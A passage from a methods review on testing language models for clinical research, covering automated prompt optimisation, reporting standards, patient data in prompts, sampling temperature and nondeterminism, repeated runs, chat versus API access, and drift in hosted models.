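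Singhvi and colleagues write that optimised prompts won in 45 of the 50 combinations, which matches their results table. They also write that the handwritten prompt beat every optimiser only once, for Llama 3.2 11B on chest X-rays. In the table, GEPA wins that combination by 21.9 to 21.0, and the handwritten prompt wins five others. Three of the five are for MedGemma 4B, the only medical model in the study. Its handwritten prompt scored 57.0 on radiology questions, 26.1 on endoscopy and 37.5 on chest X-rays, against 54.3, 24.8 and 32.7 for the best optimised prompts. No other model or prompt scored as high as 37.5 on chest X-rays. The other two wins are for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on endoscopy and Qwen2.5-VL 72B on chest X-rays. In four more combinations, the best optimiser gained less than one point over the handwritten prompt.

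Some results varied widely between the three runs. MedGemma averaged 27.6 on skin tone with random search, and the 95% interval was plus or minus 72.4. If that interval comes from the standard formula for three values, the runs had a standard deviation of about 29 points. Scores of 0, 25 and 58, for instance, would give almost the same average and interval. A hospital that ran the optimiser once could have ended up with any of the three prompts.

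An interval of zero width can also be a sign of a problem. On chest X-rays, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Llama 3.2 11B and Llama 3.2 90B all scored exactly 20.4, with no variation between runs, after prompt tuning with various optimisers. Singhvi and colleagues explain that repeated runs on small test sets often led to similar prompts and identical predictions, but this does not explain why different models had the same score. The models may have given the same answer to every X-ray, perhaps because long prompts pushed part of the input out of the context window, a problem the researchers report for this task.

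The largest relative gain, 3,358%, is MedGemma's rise from 1.9% to 65.7% on skin tone with GEPA. The three possible answers, "12", "34" and "56", stand for pairs of types on a six-point skin scale. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, so a model that simply could not distinguish skin tones should score well above 1.9%, or 2 of 104 images. MedGemma may have misunderstood the labels or given answers in a form that the exact-match rule rejected. Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored 0% with the handwritten prompt and 83.2% with SIMBA, while the smaller 7B version scored 61.5% with the handwritten prompt.

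The published prompts support this explanation. One that GEPA generated for skin tone includes the meaning of "12" (types I and II) and a description of each type. A person could have added the same information after reading a few failed answers. The gain is useful to anyone who needs correct labels, but it may not show that the prompt improved how the model interprets images. To test this, the researchers could have accepted any unambiguous answer or explained the labels in the handwritten prompt.

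The optimised prompts also drew on 500 labelled images, while the handwritten prompts came from a study that had not tuned them on these cases. The comparison therefore measures what labelled data and an optimiser together add to an untuned prompt, but not whether the optimiser would beat a person who spent a week tuning a prompt on the same 500 images, or a conventional classifier trained on them.

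### Optimised prompts for clinical text

In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) asked models whether a clinical text contained a medical error. They used GEPA to optimise the prompt published with the benchmark, with 2,189 training and 574 validation texts, all based on exam questions. The test set combined 597 texts of the same kind with 328 real hospital notes to which annotators had added errors.

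GEPA raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.9% to 78.5%. Two doctors tested in earlier work scored 79.6% and 71.6%. GPT-5 gained about 10 points on the exam-style texts and about 15 on the hospital notes. GEPA had used no hospital notes, so the instructions carried over to a different kind of text. Among the small models, Qwen3 1.7B fell from 53.9% to 51.5%, and Qwen3 0.6B stayed at about 51%. The researchers averaged the original prompt's scores over three runs but give no spread for the optimised prompts' scores, so gains or losses of a point or two may be due to chance.

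Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. With the original prompt, Qwen3 32B wrongly reported an error in 76.2% of the correct exam-style texts. GEPA's best prompt for GPT-5 includes instructions to be conservative and to accept reasonable alternative treatments. After optimisation, both models correctly passed many more error-free texts but missed slightly more real errors. A doctor who looked at the false alarms might have added the same instructions, but Myles and colleagues did not test a manually tuned prompt.

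Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, also compared GEPA with an unoptimised prompt. They used 203 artificial handover conversations between nurses, with 75% for tuning and 25% for testing. GPT-5.2 proposed the revisions, and each search was limited to 576 scoring calls. With GPT-5.2 as the model under test, F1 for checking which of a list of topics the nurses had covered was 0.77 with the unoptimised prompt and 0.85 with GEPA. F1 for marking the passages that described the patient's situation, background, assessment and recommendations rose from 0.51 to 0.76.

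The gain was much smaller, from 0.35 to 0.41, for finding passages where a nurse expressed uncertainty. The two nurses who labelled the transcripts had also disagreed about these passages (Cohen's kappa 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An optimiser can only learn a rule that the labels follow consistently. On the narrower task of finding statements such as "I don't know his allergies", GPT-5-nano's F1 rose from 0.13 to 0.84. The 95% interval for the 0.84 is wide, from 0.63 to 1.00, because few test passages fell into this category.

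Both studies used baseline prompts that nobody had tuned for the task and model, so neither shows that software tunes prompts better than a person does. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) included a manual arm, on 250 maths problems with a DeepSeek model. GEPA raised the score significantly, from 85.2% to 90.8%, while manual prompt engineering added 2.0 points, which was not significant. The paper warns that these figures are for the prompt from one GEPA run, and that another run might not do as well.

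Yao, Jaafar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Clinicians Know How to Prompt?*, had medical experts, people without medical training, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improve prompts for writing clinical notes. GPT-4's prompts gave the most consistent quality across the sections of a note. Experts who edited the optimised prompts kept the quality of the content and preferred their own changes. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend optimising with GPT-4 first and letting experts adapt the result. Clinicians' preference for their own wording is weak evidence that it is more accurate, but it may affect whether they use a tool.

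In Chuang and colleagues' study of dental notes, each small model wrote, checked and revised its own prompts, so no text left the institution. For each type of information, a model revised a prompt until it reached an F1 of 0.8 on validation cases, for up to five rounds. The tuning used 200 notes labelled by dentists, and the final test used another 1,000. With a single prompt, Qwen2.5 7B's F1 on the test notes ranged from 0.534 to 0.657 across generation rounds, so the researchers combined several prompts. Qwen2.5 14B did best, with an F1 of 0.780 before any further training. The study did not compare these prompts with handwritten ones.

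The models' scores on their own tuning data overestimated their performance on the 1,000 test notes. Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.884 on the tuning data and 0.780 on the test notes, and OLMo 2 13B scored 0.809 and 0.635. Both sets of scores ranked the models similarly (Kendall's tau 0.82), so the tuning scores could help a hospital choose a model, but it should not quote them as accuracy. Prompt generation took between four and sixteen hours for the ten models that finished. The researchers stopped two others, one after more than two days and the other after more than four.

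As a middle option between hand tuning and a full search, researchers can test combinations of expert-written prompt parts. *clickBrick prompt engineering* (2026) did this in psychiatry with two locally run open-weight models. Software added parts such as a professional role, a definition of the symptom, labelled examples and a request to reason step by step. A clinician wrote every sentence. Four optional parts give at most 16 combinations, few enough to publish with all their scores. This method cannot find useful instructions that the experts did not think of.

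### What a study has to report

Reporting only "we optimised the prompt with DSPy" leaves out most of what determined the result. DSPy contains many optimisers, and their defaults can change between releases, so a paper needs to give the optimiser's name, the library version and any settings that differ from the defaults. It also needs to name the model that proposed the prompts. For the GEPA optimiser this is the reflection model, which DSPy requires the user to specify. When Myles and colleagues tuned prompts for Qwen3 0.6B, using GPT-5 as the reflection model gave much worse validation scores than using Qwen3 0.6B itself.

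The metric is best published as code, because small details, such as whether "Asthma: present" counts as "present", can change which prompt is selected. The paper should also state the search budget and which cases were used for examples, feedback, selection and testing.

Researchers should report the random seeds too, although a seed may not be enough to recreate the prompt. In SIMBA, the seed controls the order of the cases and the random choices between candidates, but not a hosted model's answers, and one different answer early in the search can lead to different rules later. Researchers therefore have to report the final prompt in full, including its examples. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025), which covers question answering on health records, released all its manual and optimised templates with the code.

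Readers can find problems in a published prompt that they could not find from its score alone. The prompt that SIMBA produced for Gemma 3 12B on chest X-rays includes a remark about one training case, in which "the module immediately jumped to consolidation". The same paragraph appears twice. The prompt printed for skin diagnosis with Llama 3.2 90B contains two paragraphs on choosing a skin tone group, which belong to the other skin task. Either the researchers printed the wrong text or the optimiser mixed instructions for two tasks.

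Researchers also need to say whether a score belongs to one prompt or to the optimisation procedure. The averages in Prompt Triage estimate the score a team could expect if it drew 500 cases and ran the optimiser. A hospital that installs one of the three prompts needs that prompt's own score. Reporting every run provides both scores, but if researchers choose the best run by its test score, that score is inflated, which the test set was meant to prevent.

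A methods section can cover all this in one paragraph:

> We tuned the prompt for {model snapshot} with {optimiser, library and version}, starting from the prompt in Appendix A. {Proposer model and version} generated the edits. The search used {number} training and {number} validation cases, the metric in Appendix B, seeds {numbers} and at most {number} requests. We ran it {number} times. Appendix C gives every final prompt and its score on {number} separate test cases.

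### Patient data inside the prompt

Publishing the full prompt can conflict with patient privacy. BootstrapFewShot, MIPROv2 and SIMBA all copy training cases into the prompt. If those cases are real discharge summaries, the saved file and any appendix or code repository that reproduces it contain patient records. SIMBA keeps up to 100,000 characters of each input field by default, which is enough for a whole summary and often much more.

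Every later request also includes the examples, so a hospital that uses a hosted model sends the same few patients' records to the provider each time it asks about another patient. Permission to process a patient's record for that patient's own care may not cover this use.

Prompts that contain only instructions are safer, but they can still include details from training cases, as the remark about consolidation shows. Names, dates or an unusual combination of diagnoses could get into a rule in the same way. Myles and colleagues point out that clinicians can read an optimised prompt and check it for leaked data before using it, which is much harder to do with a model whose weights were trained on patient records. Software can help by searching the prompt for phrases that also appear in the training notes.

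A privacy check of the final prompt does not cover data sent during the search. GEPA's reflection model receives case texts and the task model's answers, so a hospital that runs its task model locally but uses GPT-5 for reflection sends patient data to an outside company. Myles and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models could also improve prompts for smaller ones, so a hospital can run both models on its own computers. Chuang and colleagues also kept everything local. Their checks normally rejected prompts that contained examples, but they switched off that rule in some settings, including the best-performing ones. Prompts from those settings would still need a privacy review before publication.

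The simplest solution is to tune on artificial cases, as Conway and colleagues did, although such cases may be tidier than real records. Researchers can also let the optimiser change only the instructions, or replace the real examples with invented ones after the search. Replacing examples creates a new prompt, so the team has to score the version it will publish. If the team removes the examples only from the paper, readers will see a prompt that did not produce the reported result.

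### Using the prompt with another model

Prompt wording optimised for one model may be less useful for another. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by tuning prompts on Qwen3 8B and using them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's average across the six tasks rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points when they tuned the prompts directly on it. Prompts that MIPROv2 tuned directly on GPT-4.1 Mini raised the average by only 5.6 points.

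The results behind this average varied by task. On questions that require information from several documents, the starting prompt scored 38.0%, the transferred prompt 65.7% and the directly tuned prompt 69.0%. On one set of maths problems, the transferred prompt scored 59.3%, barely above the starting prompt's 58.2%, while the directly tuned prompt scored 64.1%. On checking claims against documents, the transferred prompt scored higher than the directly tuned one, 54.7% to 51.7%.

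None of these tasks was clinical. Singhvi, Myles, Conway and their colleagues tuned a separate prompt for each model, so their results do not show how well a clinical prompt tuned for one model works on a different model.

Instructions that define the task, such as what counts as asthma, are likely to help any model that can follow them, but instructions that correct one model's tendencies may not help others. GEPA's prompt instructed GPT-5 to be conservative because GPT-5 reported too many errors, and the same instruction could make a later model that raises fewer false alarms miss real errors. Solved examples may also stop being useful, as they did with o1-preview.

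A team that moves to a new model version can check whether its earlier prompt tuning still helps by running three prompts on its development cases with the new model: the starting prompt, the old optimised prompt and a newly optimised one. If the old optimised prompt no longer beats the starting prompt, the tuning has not carried over. If the newly optimised prompt is only slightly better than the old one, the team may prefer to keep the old wording, which clinicians have already reviewed, and avoid changing the prompt and the model at the same time.

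## Settings, repeated runs and access route

Two teams can send the same prompt to the same model version and still get different results, because their settings or access routes may differ and because answers vary from run to run.

### How software picks each word

For each position in an answer, the model gives a score to every token it could write next. Software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which matching models also use for labels:

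P(k) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zₖ is the score for token k and T is the temperature. Suppose the next word is a diagnosis, and the scores are 2 for "cholangitis" (an infection of the bile ducts), 1 for "sepsis" and 0 for "dehydration". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%, and at 0.25 "cholangitis" reaches 98%. The formula can't be used at a temperature of 0, because it would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

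Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the software keeps "cholangitis" and "sepsis", whose combined probability is 91%, and drops "dehydration". It then picks one of the two, with probabilities of 73% and 27% respectively.

A seed is the starting number for the software's random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers, and therefore the same answer if the probabilities are also the same.

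### Four emergency cases at five temperatures

Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, measured how much temperature affects a model's diagnoses. They took four cases from a login-protected training course for emergency doctors, so the cases were unlikely to be in the model's training data. The diagnoses were cholangitis, carbon monoxide poisoning, cryptococcal meningitis (a fungal infection around the brain) and myxedema coma (a dangerous complication of an underactive thyroid). They sent each case, with and without the physical examination findings, to one GPT-4o snapshot 250 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, giving 10,000 answers. Each answer had to list exactly three diagnoses, with the most likely first.

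With the examination findings, the first diagnosis was correct in every run at temperature 0 and in 89.4% of runs at temperature 1. The average number of distinct diagnoses per case, counting all three listed diagnoses over 250 runs, rose from 4.5 to 26.25. This count treats a diagnosis that appeared once the same as one that appeared in every run, so it shows the range of answers but not how often a user would see the unusual ones.

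Most of the drop in accuracy came from the cholangitis case, where accuracy fell from 100% to 70.4%. It fell to 88.8% for meningitis and 98.4% for myxedema coma, and stayed at 100% for carbon monoxide poisoning.

A low temperature helps only when the model's most probable answer is right, although Jarrett and colleagues recommend low temperatures where reliability matters. Without the examination findings, GPT-4o never put myxedema coma first at temperature 0, but did so in 9.2% of runs at temperature 1. It never listed cholangitis at any temperature. A team that ran these cases once at temperature 0 would have got the wrong answer in both, and repeating the runs at that temperature would not have corrected it.

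Temperature may also matter less when the answer is in the text. *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction* asked GPT-4o whether 250 records of cat visits mentioned six clinical signs. Average sensitivity and specificity were above 96% at every temperature. However, the researchers used the most common answer from five runs at each temperature, which hides much of the variation between runs.

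### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

In three of the four emergency cases, GPT-4o listed more than three distinct diagnoses across the 250 runs at temperature 0. Each list had only three places, so the lists cannot all have been the same, even though temperature 0 is supposed to make the software choose the most probable token every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the calculations that produce an answer give exactly the same result each time the server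 processes exactly the same set of requests. The unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, a common explanation, is therefore not the main cause.

To save time, a provider's server processes requests from several users together, in a batch whose contents vary and whose size depends on traffic. The software splits long sums differently depending on batch size, which changes the rounding and slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the top token can change when the two highest scores are close. The model then continues its answer from a different token.

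Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software took 42 seconds in a speed test, up from 26. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one rewritten routine was up to seven times slower than the standard one, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why few real services use this approach.

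Other ways of speeding up a server can also change results. *Vosti* (2026) lists splitting long prompts into chunks, reusing stored calculations and computing several possible next words at once.

A hosted model can give different answers even with a fixed seed. The seed controls only the random draws, not the scores (*The Token Not Taken* (2026)), and rounding differences shift the probabilities at higher temperatures too (*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026)).

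Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves have more control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Thinking Machines warns that a different graphics processor or software version may still change the computed numbers, so a study that depends on identical answers has to report the processor and software version.

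### From temperature to reasoning effort

Researchers can no longer set the temperature on many current models. OpenAI's changelog states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support custom values for temperature or top-p, so a paper that reports testing it at temperature 0 must contain a mistake. The model also does not return token probabilities, which some studies use to measure a model's confidence. GPT-5 rejected a temperature of 0.2 with the error "Only the default (1) value is supported," according to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 models*. Some models accept a temperature only when reasoning is off. A table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none", while OpenAI's earlier reasoning models accept neither.

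For these models, the main setting to report is reasoning effort. OpenAI's API defines seven levels, beginning with "none", "minimal" and "low", but not every model supports all of them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has no "none" level.

The reasoning effort that researchers request does not determine how much reasoning a model does. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, counted reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working through a problem. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of requests, Claude Sonnet 5 in 99.1% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, it used a median of seven. A paper that reports only "low reasoning effort" may therefore describe a model that did almost no reasoning. Reporting the median number of reasoning tokens and the share of requests with none would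 show this.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Repeated runs measure chance variation but not sensitivity to wording, and Huang's study makes it possible to compare the two. It tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas, 18 of which were in the main analysis. The models ran in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in model and reasoning setting. Huang sent every question as a separate API request at temperature 1, with no system prompt except a one-line format instruction for the two Gemini models. The study used 1.35 million requests.

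In one part of the study, the models rated how acceptable each of two courses of action was. Huang asked for these ratings in 24 ways that should all give the same result. The questions varied in their scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), their wording (whether the action was acceptable, was right or should happen), which end of the scale was favourable, and which course of action they covered. Huang repeated the questions and split the variance across the question forms into a part due to differences between repeats and a part due to the form itself.

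Repeat noise made up a median of 9.8% of this variance across the 23 configurations, and 27.9% at most. The form of the question made up the rest. Of the variance due to form, 44.6% came from the choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should", and only 2–3% from the choice of scale. When Huang repeated a question, all the answers matched in 40% of cases, even at temperature 1. A researcher might conclude from those repeats that the model's rating was stable, although another wording could have changed it.

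Huang asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. With "yes" printed first and reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions almost every time. Repeating either question would therefore have given highly consistent answers, even though the answers to the two questions implied opposite judgements. On a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both, the model scored −0.91 with reasoning off and −0.22 with a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens. Both figures exclude some answers that the software could not read.

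The 9.8% figure comes from moral dilemmas, so it is not an estimate for medicine. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, and Huang found that the yes-or-no effects were largest where a model was close to undecided. Clinical questions with clear answers may produce less variation of both kinds. The figure would also change with a different question form or number of repeats.

Even so, the result suggests how to divide a limited number of requests. With 15 requests per case, a team can see the effects of both wording and chance by running five wordings three times each, but only the effect of chance by running one wording 15 times.

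### Chat product or API

A chat product controls many of the conditions that researchers can set themselves through an API.

| Condition | Chat product | API |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the one the product offers that day | a snapshot or alias that the researcher names |
| System prompt | the provider's, often unpublished | the researcher's, or none |
| Temperature | usually hidden | adjustable on some models, fixed on others |
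| Web search | may be on by default | normally off unless the request includes it |
| Earlier cases | can affect answers through the session or saved memory | have no effect unless the request includes them |

The model may also differ between the two routes. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the newest model in ChatGPT for paying users, but OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for software that uses the API. A study of "OpenAI's latest model" could have used either.

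An API request can also include more than a model and a prompt. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare versions of four models through its API, with additional software for clinical questions and web search that uses a dedicated index of medical sources. If a study used one of these versions and reported only "GPT-6.2 Astra", another team would probably repeat it with the ordinary model.

Providers may also add text to a direct API request. Huang found that setting a manual reasoning budget added 29 input tokens to otherwise identical requests, which the provider must have added.

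Command-line programs, which developers use to run models as coding assistants, add far more text. Huang intercepted their requests and found that Claude's program added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools to a question. OpenAI's Codex program added a 21,335-character prompt and eight tools. Both programs still added some text with every optional feature switched off.

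The effect of this extra text seems to depend on the model. For Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off, the share of answers that Huang's software could read differed by 41 percentage points between the command-line program and the API, but for GPT-5.5 the difference was 0.2 points. Huang collected the command-line and API answers at different times, so changes to the hosted models may explain part of the difference. For research, Huang recommends direct API requests with recorded settings and advises against command-line programs with default settings.

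A chat product is the right choice when the research question is what patients or doctors get from that product, while the API is better for finding out what a model can do under fixed conditions. Results from one route do not necessarily apply to the other. Researchers using a chat product can start a new chat for each case, turn off memory, and report the subscription plan, the model selected, the dates and whether search was on.

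### How many runs, and how to combine them

McKinney and colleagues recommend running each case several times with fixed settings and comparing models on the same cases. They do not say how many runs to use, and the right number depends on what the study is measuring.

To estimate average accuracy, a few runs are enough. With n cases and r runs of each, the standard error of the accuracy is:

SE = √((B + W/r)/n)

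B is the variance between cases in the probability of a correct answer, which arises because some cases are harder than others. W is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs per case reduce only the part due to W, while more cases reduce both parts.

The ChatGPT experiment with 450 questions and three rounds provides realistic values for W and B. The model was right in only one or two rounds on 14.7% of the questions, which gives a W of about 0.049. Average accuracy was 85.7%, so B and W add up to 0.857 × 0.143, or about 0.123. The standard error of accuracy is 1.65 percentage points with one run per question, 1.41 with three and 1.28 with an unlimited number. Asking 1,350 different questions once each takes as many requests as asking 450 questions three times, but would reduce the standard error to 0.95 points. Three to five runs per case are therefore reasonable for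 most accuracy studies, and extra requests are better used on more cases or wordings.

A study needs many more runs to find rare errors. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of runs, five runs will miss it 95% of the time, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. Jarrett and colleagues' 250 runs had a 95% chance of seeing any particular answer that the model gave at least 1.2% of the time.

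Researchers also have to decide in advance how to combine the runs, because each method answers a different question. Suppose a model is right on a certain case in 60% of runs, and the researchers run it five times:

- Averaging the runs gives an expected score of 60%, the accuracy that a user who asks once can expect.
- Taking the most common answer, if every run gives either the right answer or the same wrong one, is correct 68% of the time. This describes a tool that asks five times and takes a vote. For a case that the model gets right in 40% of runs, voting lowers accuracy to 32%.
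- Counting the case as correct if any run is right gives 99%, which overstates accuracy for anyone who does not already know the answer.

The case is the unit of analysis, however many times each one is run. At temperature 1, Jarrett and colleagues had 1,000 answers that included examination findings, 250 for each of four cases. Treating these answers as independent would give a standard error of about 1 percentage point. But accuracy on the four cases was 70.4%, 88.8%, 98.4% and 100%, and the standard error calculated from these figures is 6.8 points. The study measured GPT-4o's accuracy on these four cases precisely but provides little evidence about emergency patients in general. Its statistical models accounted for the grouping of answers by case, but such methods are unreliable with only four groups. Huang's intervals treat the dilemma as the unit for the same reason, so they rest on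 at most 18 dilemmas despite the 1.35 million requests.

Researchers can calculate the share of correct runs for each case and then average these shares. They can use a bootstrap to get a confidence interval. Software draws n cases at random from the original n, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of a case together, and recalculates the average. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. To compare two models, researchers subtract one model's share from the other's for each case and bootstrap the differences.

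Papers should report the average accuracy together with the accuracy of each run and the percentage of cases in which the answer changed between runs. Average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change, as it did in the ChatGPT experiment.

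## Silent updates to hosted models

Repeated runs on one day do not show whether a hosted model's answers will change over the following year. Researchers call this change drift, but they often use the word for any difference in answers between two dates, whatever the cause. If they tested a newer model the second time, they can return to the old one for as long as the provider offers it. Nobody outside the company can undo a change the provider made to the software around an unchanged model.

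### Four kinds of change

The most visible change is a new model name. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave three chat products 12 cases of thyroid nodules and thyroid cancer in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini chose a different management option in 7 cases, Copilot in 5 and ChatGPT in 4. But Gemini used Gemini 1.0 Pro in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, so its result compares two differently named models. Many reports of drift make the same kind of comparison, including the residency exam study that tested GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024.

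A provider can also point an existing name to a different model, as OpenAI does with its alias chat-latest. The same can happen to names that do not look like aliases. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that since 8 October 2026 Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google documented the switch, but programs still using the old name would have received answers from the new model.

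The company behind a chat product can change the text or software around the model without changing the model itself. It might add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to recommend seeing a doctor, which could change answers across a set of triage questions. It might also tighten a safety filter so the product stops answering questions about drug doses.

Finally, the provider can change the serving system (the hardware and software that run the model) without changing the identifier or the weights. This includes changes to safety filters or default settings when they affect an API.

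| What changes | Does the name stay the same? | Where a researcher could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher or product uses a newly named model | No | The model names in the paper |
| The provider points a name to a different model | Yes | The provider's changelog |
| The company edits a chat product's system prompt or filters | Yes | Published system prompts, if there are any |
| The provider changes the serving system | Yes | Usually nowhere |

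Even documented changes may come with little warning. Facchini examined the documentation, policies and contracts of six firms and found that the firms promise between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. Most of these promises are in documents that the provider can edit. In the two cases Facchini could check, the provider had not kept to its notice period.

### Flipped answers and McNemar's test

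Suppose researchers run the same n cases through a system on two dates. Let b be the number of cases it got right the first time and wrong the second, and c the number it got wrong first and right second. As in a comparison of two prompts, the change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, and the share of cases that flipped between right and wrong is (b + c)/n. With 300 cases and 30 flips in each direction, accuracy stays the same although 20% of the cases flipped. When there are more than two possible answers, a wrong answer can also change to another wrong one, so counting every changed answer is better.

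The first formula gives a quick check on a published paper, because c − b must equal the change in the number of correct answers. Effraimidis and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Copilot each agreed with the guidelines in 8 cases at first and in 10 later. They also report that each product's answers moved towards the guidelines in three cases and away from them in two, which would give a later total of 9 rather than 10.

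McNemar's test asks whether the flips go mainly in one direction. If the system's accuracy has not changed, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed flips:

p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, s)] / 2ᵐ

Here m is b + c, s is the smaller of b and c, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Researchers report any result above 1 as 1. With 8 flips in one direction and 4 in the other, p is 2 × 794/4,096, or 0.39, so chance could easily produce that split.

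If 30 answers change from correct to incorrect and 30 from incorrect to correct, p is 1 even though 60 answers have changed. A high p-value therefore means only that the test found no change in accuracy, and the system's answers may still have been unstable.

Answers also vary between runs, so a high flip rate does not prove that a model was updated. In the experiment that put 450 questions to ChatGPT three times, the model was right in only one or two rounds on 14.7% of the questions. For each of these questions, two of the three pairs of rounds disagree on whether the answer was right, so a pair of rounds differed on about 9.8% of all questions on average. If a team repeated the test a month later and found that 10% of answers had flipped, it would have no evidence of an update. To detect one, the team also needs the flip rate between runs on the same date.

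### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, credits Chen, Zaharia and Zou with the first detailed account of drift. In 2023 they gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. The first version of their paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

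Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%. GPT-4's score might therefore have fallen only because its usual guess had changed, not because it had lost an ability.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added non-prime numbers. In the revised paper, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a test with as many primes as non-primes, so the June version did little better. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the non-primes right, so it was doing more than repeating one answer. The revised result still shows a large change in behaviour, but much smaller than the original figures suggested. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute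 part of the change to the June version following step-by-step instructions less often.

They also tested the models on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed between the two versions, as did 27.9% of GPT-3.5's. Most of these changes cancelled out in the overall score, because the June versions corrected some mistakes and made new ones.

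Zhu and Zhang (2026) note in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* that this work compared different dated snapshots. A researcher could request either version of GPT-4 by name, as Reese and colleagues did for their diagnostic cases that summer. The update was silent only for people who used ChatGPT or the general name gpt-4, since the name they saw stayed the same.

### Trial interviews at three dates

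Drift can also affect clinical research that uses a model as a tool. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, used recordings from a Chinese trial of tests for coronary artery disease. Staff had phoned participants a year after they joined, and software transcribed 1,046 of the interviews. For each transcript, the models had to determine whether the person on the phone was the participant and whether the participant had died, been hospitalised, had surgery or taken medication, answering "yes", "no", "uncertain" or "not mentioned". Experienced follow-up staff listened to the recordings and gave the reference answers.

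Shi and colleagues first compared three GPT-4 prompts on all the interviews. GPT-4's answers agreed with the reference answers 87.6% of the time with a zero-shot prompt, 86.8% with a prompt that included one solved example, and 86.0% with a zero-shot prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The 1.6-point gap between the best and worst prompts was statistically significant but small.

They then ran the zero-shot prompt on the 321 recordings from one hospital at three dates.

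| GPT-4 (%) | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 87.5 | 83.4 | 87.3 |
| Sensitivity | 96.1 | 94.7 | 91.7 |
| Specificity | 90.8 | 80.8 | 97.5 |

Agreement was almost the same on the first and last dates, but GPT-4 made different mistakes. It got about 19% of true "no" answers wrong in January 2024, compared with 2–3% in April 2025. Over the whole period, the share of true "yes" answers that it missed rose from about 4% to 8%. A trial team that wants to catch every death and hospital stay would care more about the missed "yes" answers than about overall agreement.

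In this study, agreement varied more between dates (4.1 points) than between prompts (1.6 points), although the prompt comparison used interviews from three hospitals and the date comparison from only one. The three prompts were also written by the same team and covered a narrow range of wordings. Differences between prompts were much larger when Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues collected instructions from twelve medical professionals.

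The paper does not show what had changed between the dates. It identifies the GPT-4 versions only as "2023.09", "2024.01" and "2025.04", although it gives full release dates for the other commercial models, such as 20 November 2024 for GPT-4o. Judging by their names, the two snapshots on OpenAI's GPT-4 page, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, both predate September 2023. If the researchers requested gpt-4 through OpenAI's API, they may have tested the same snapshot all three times, and the differences would come from the serving system or from chance. If they used the ChatGPT website or one of the later versions in Microsoft's catalogue, they probably tested different models.

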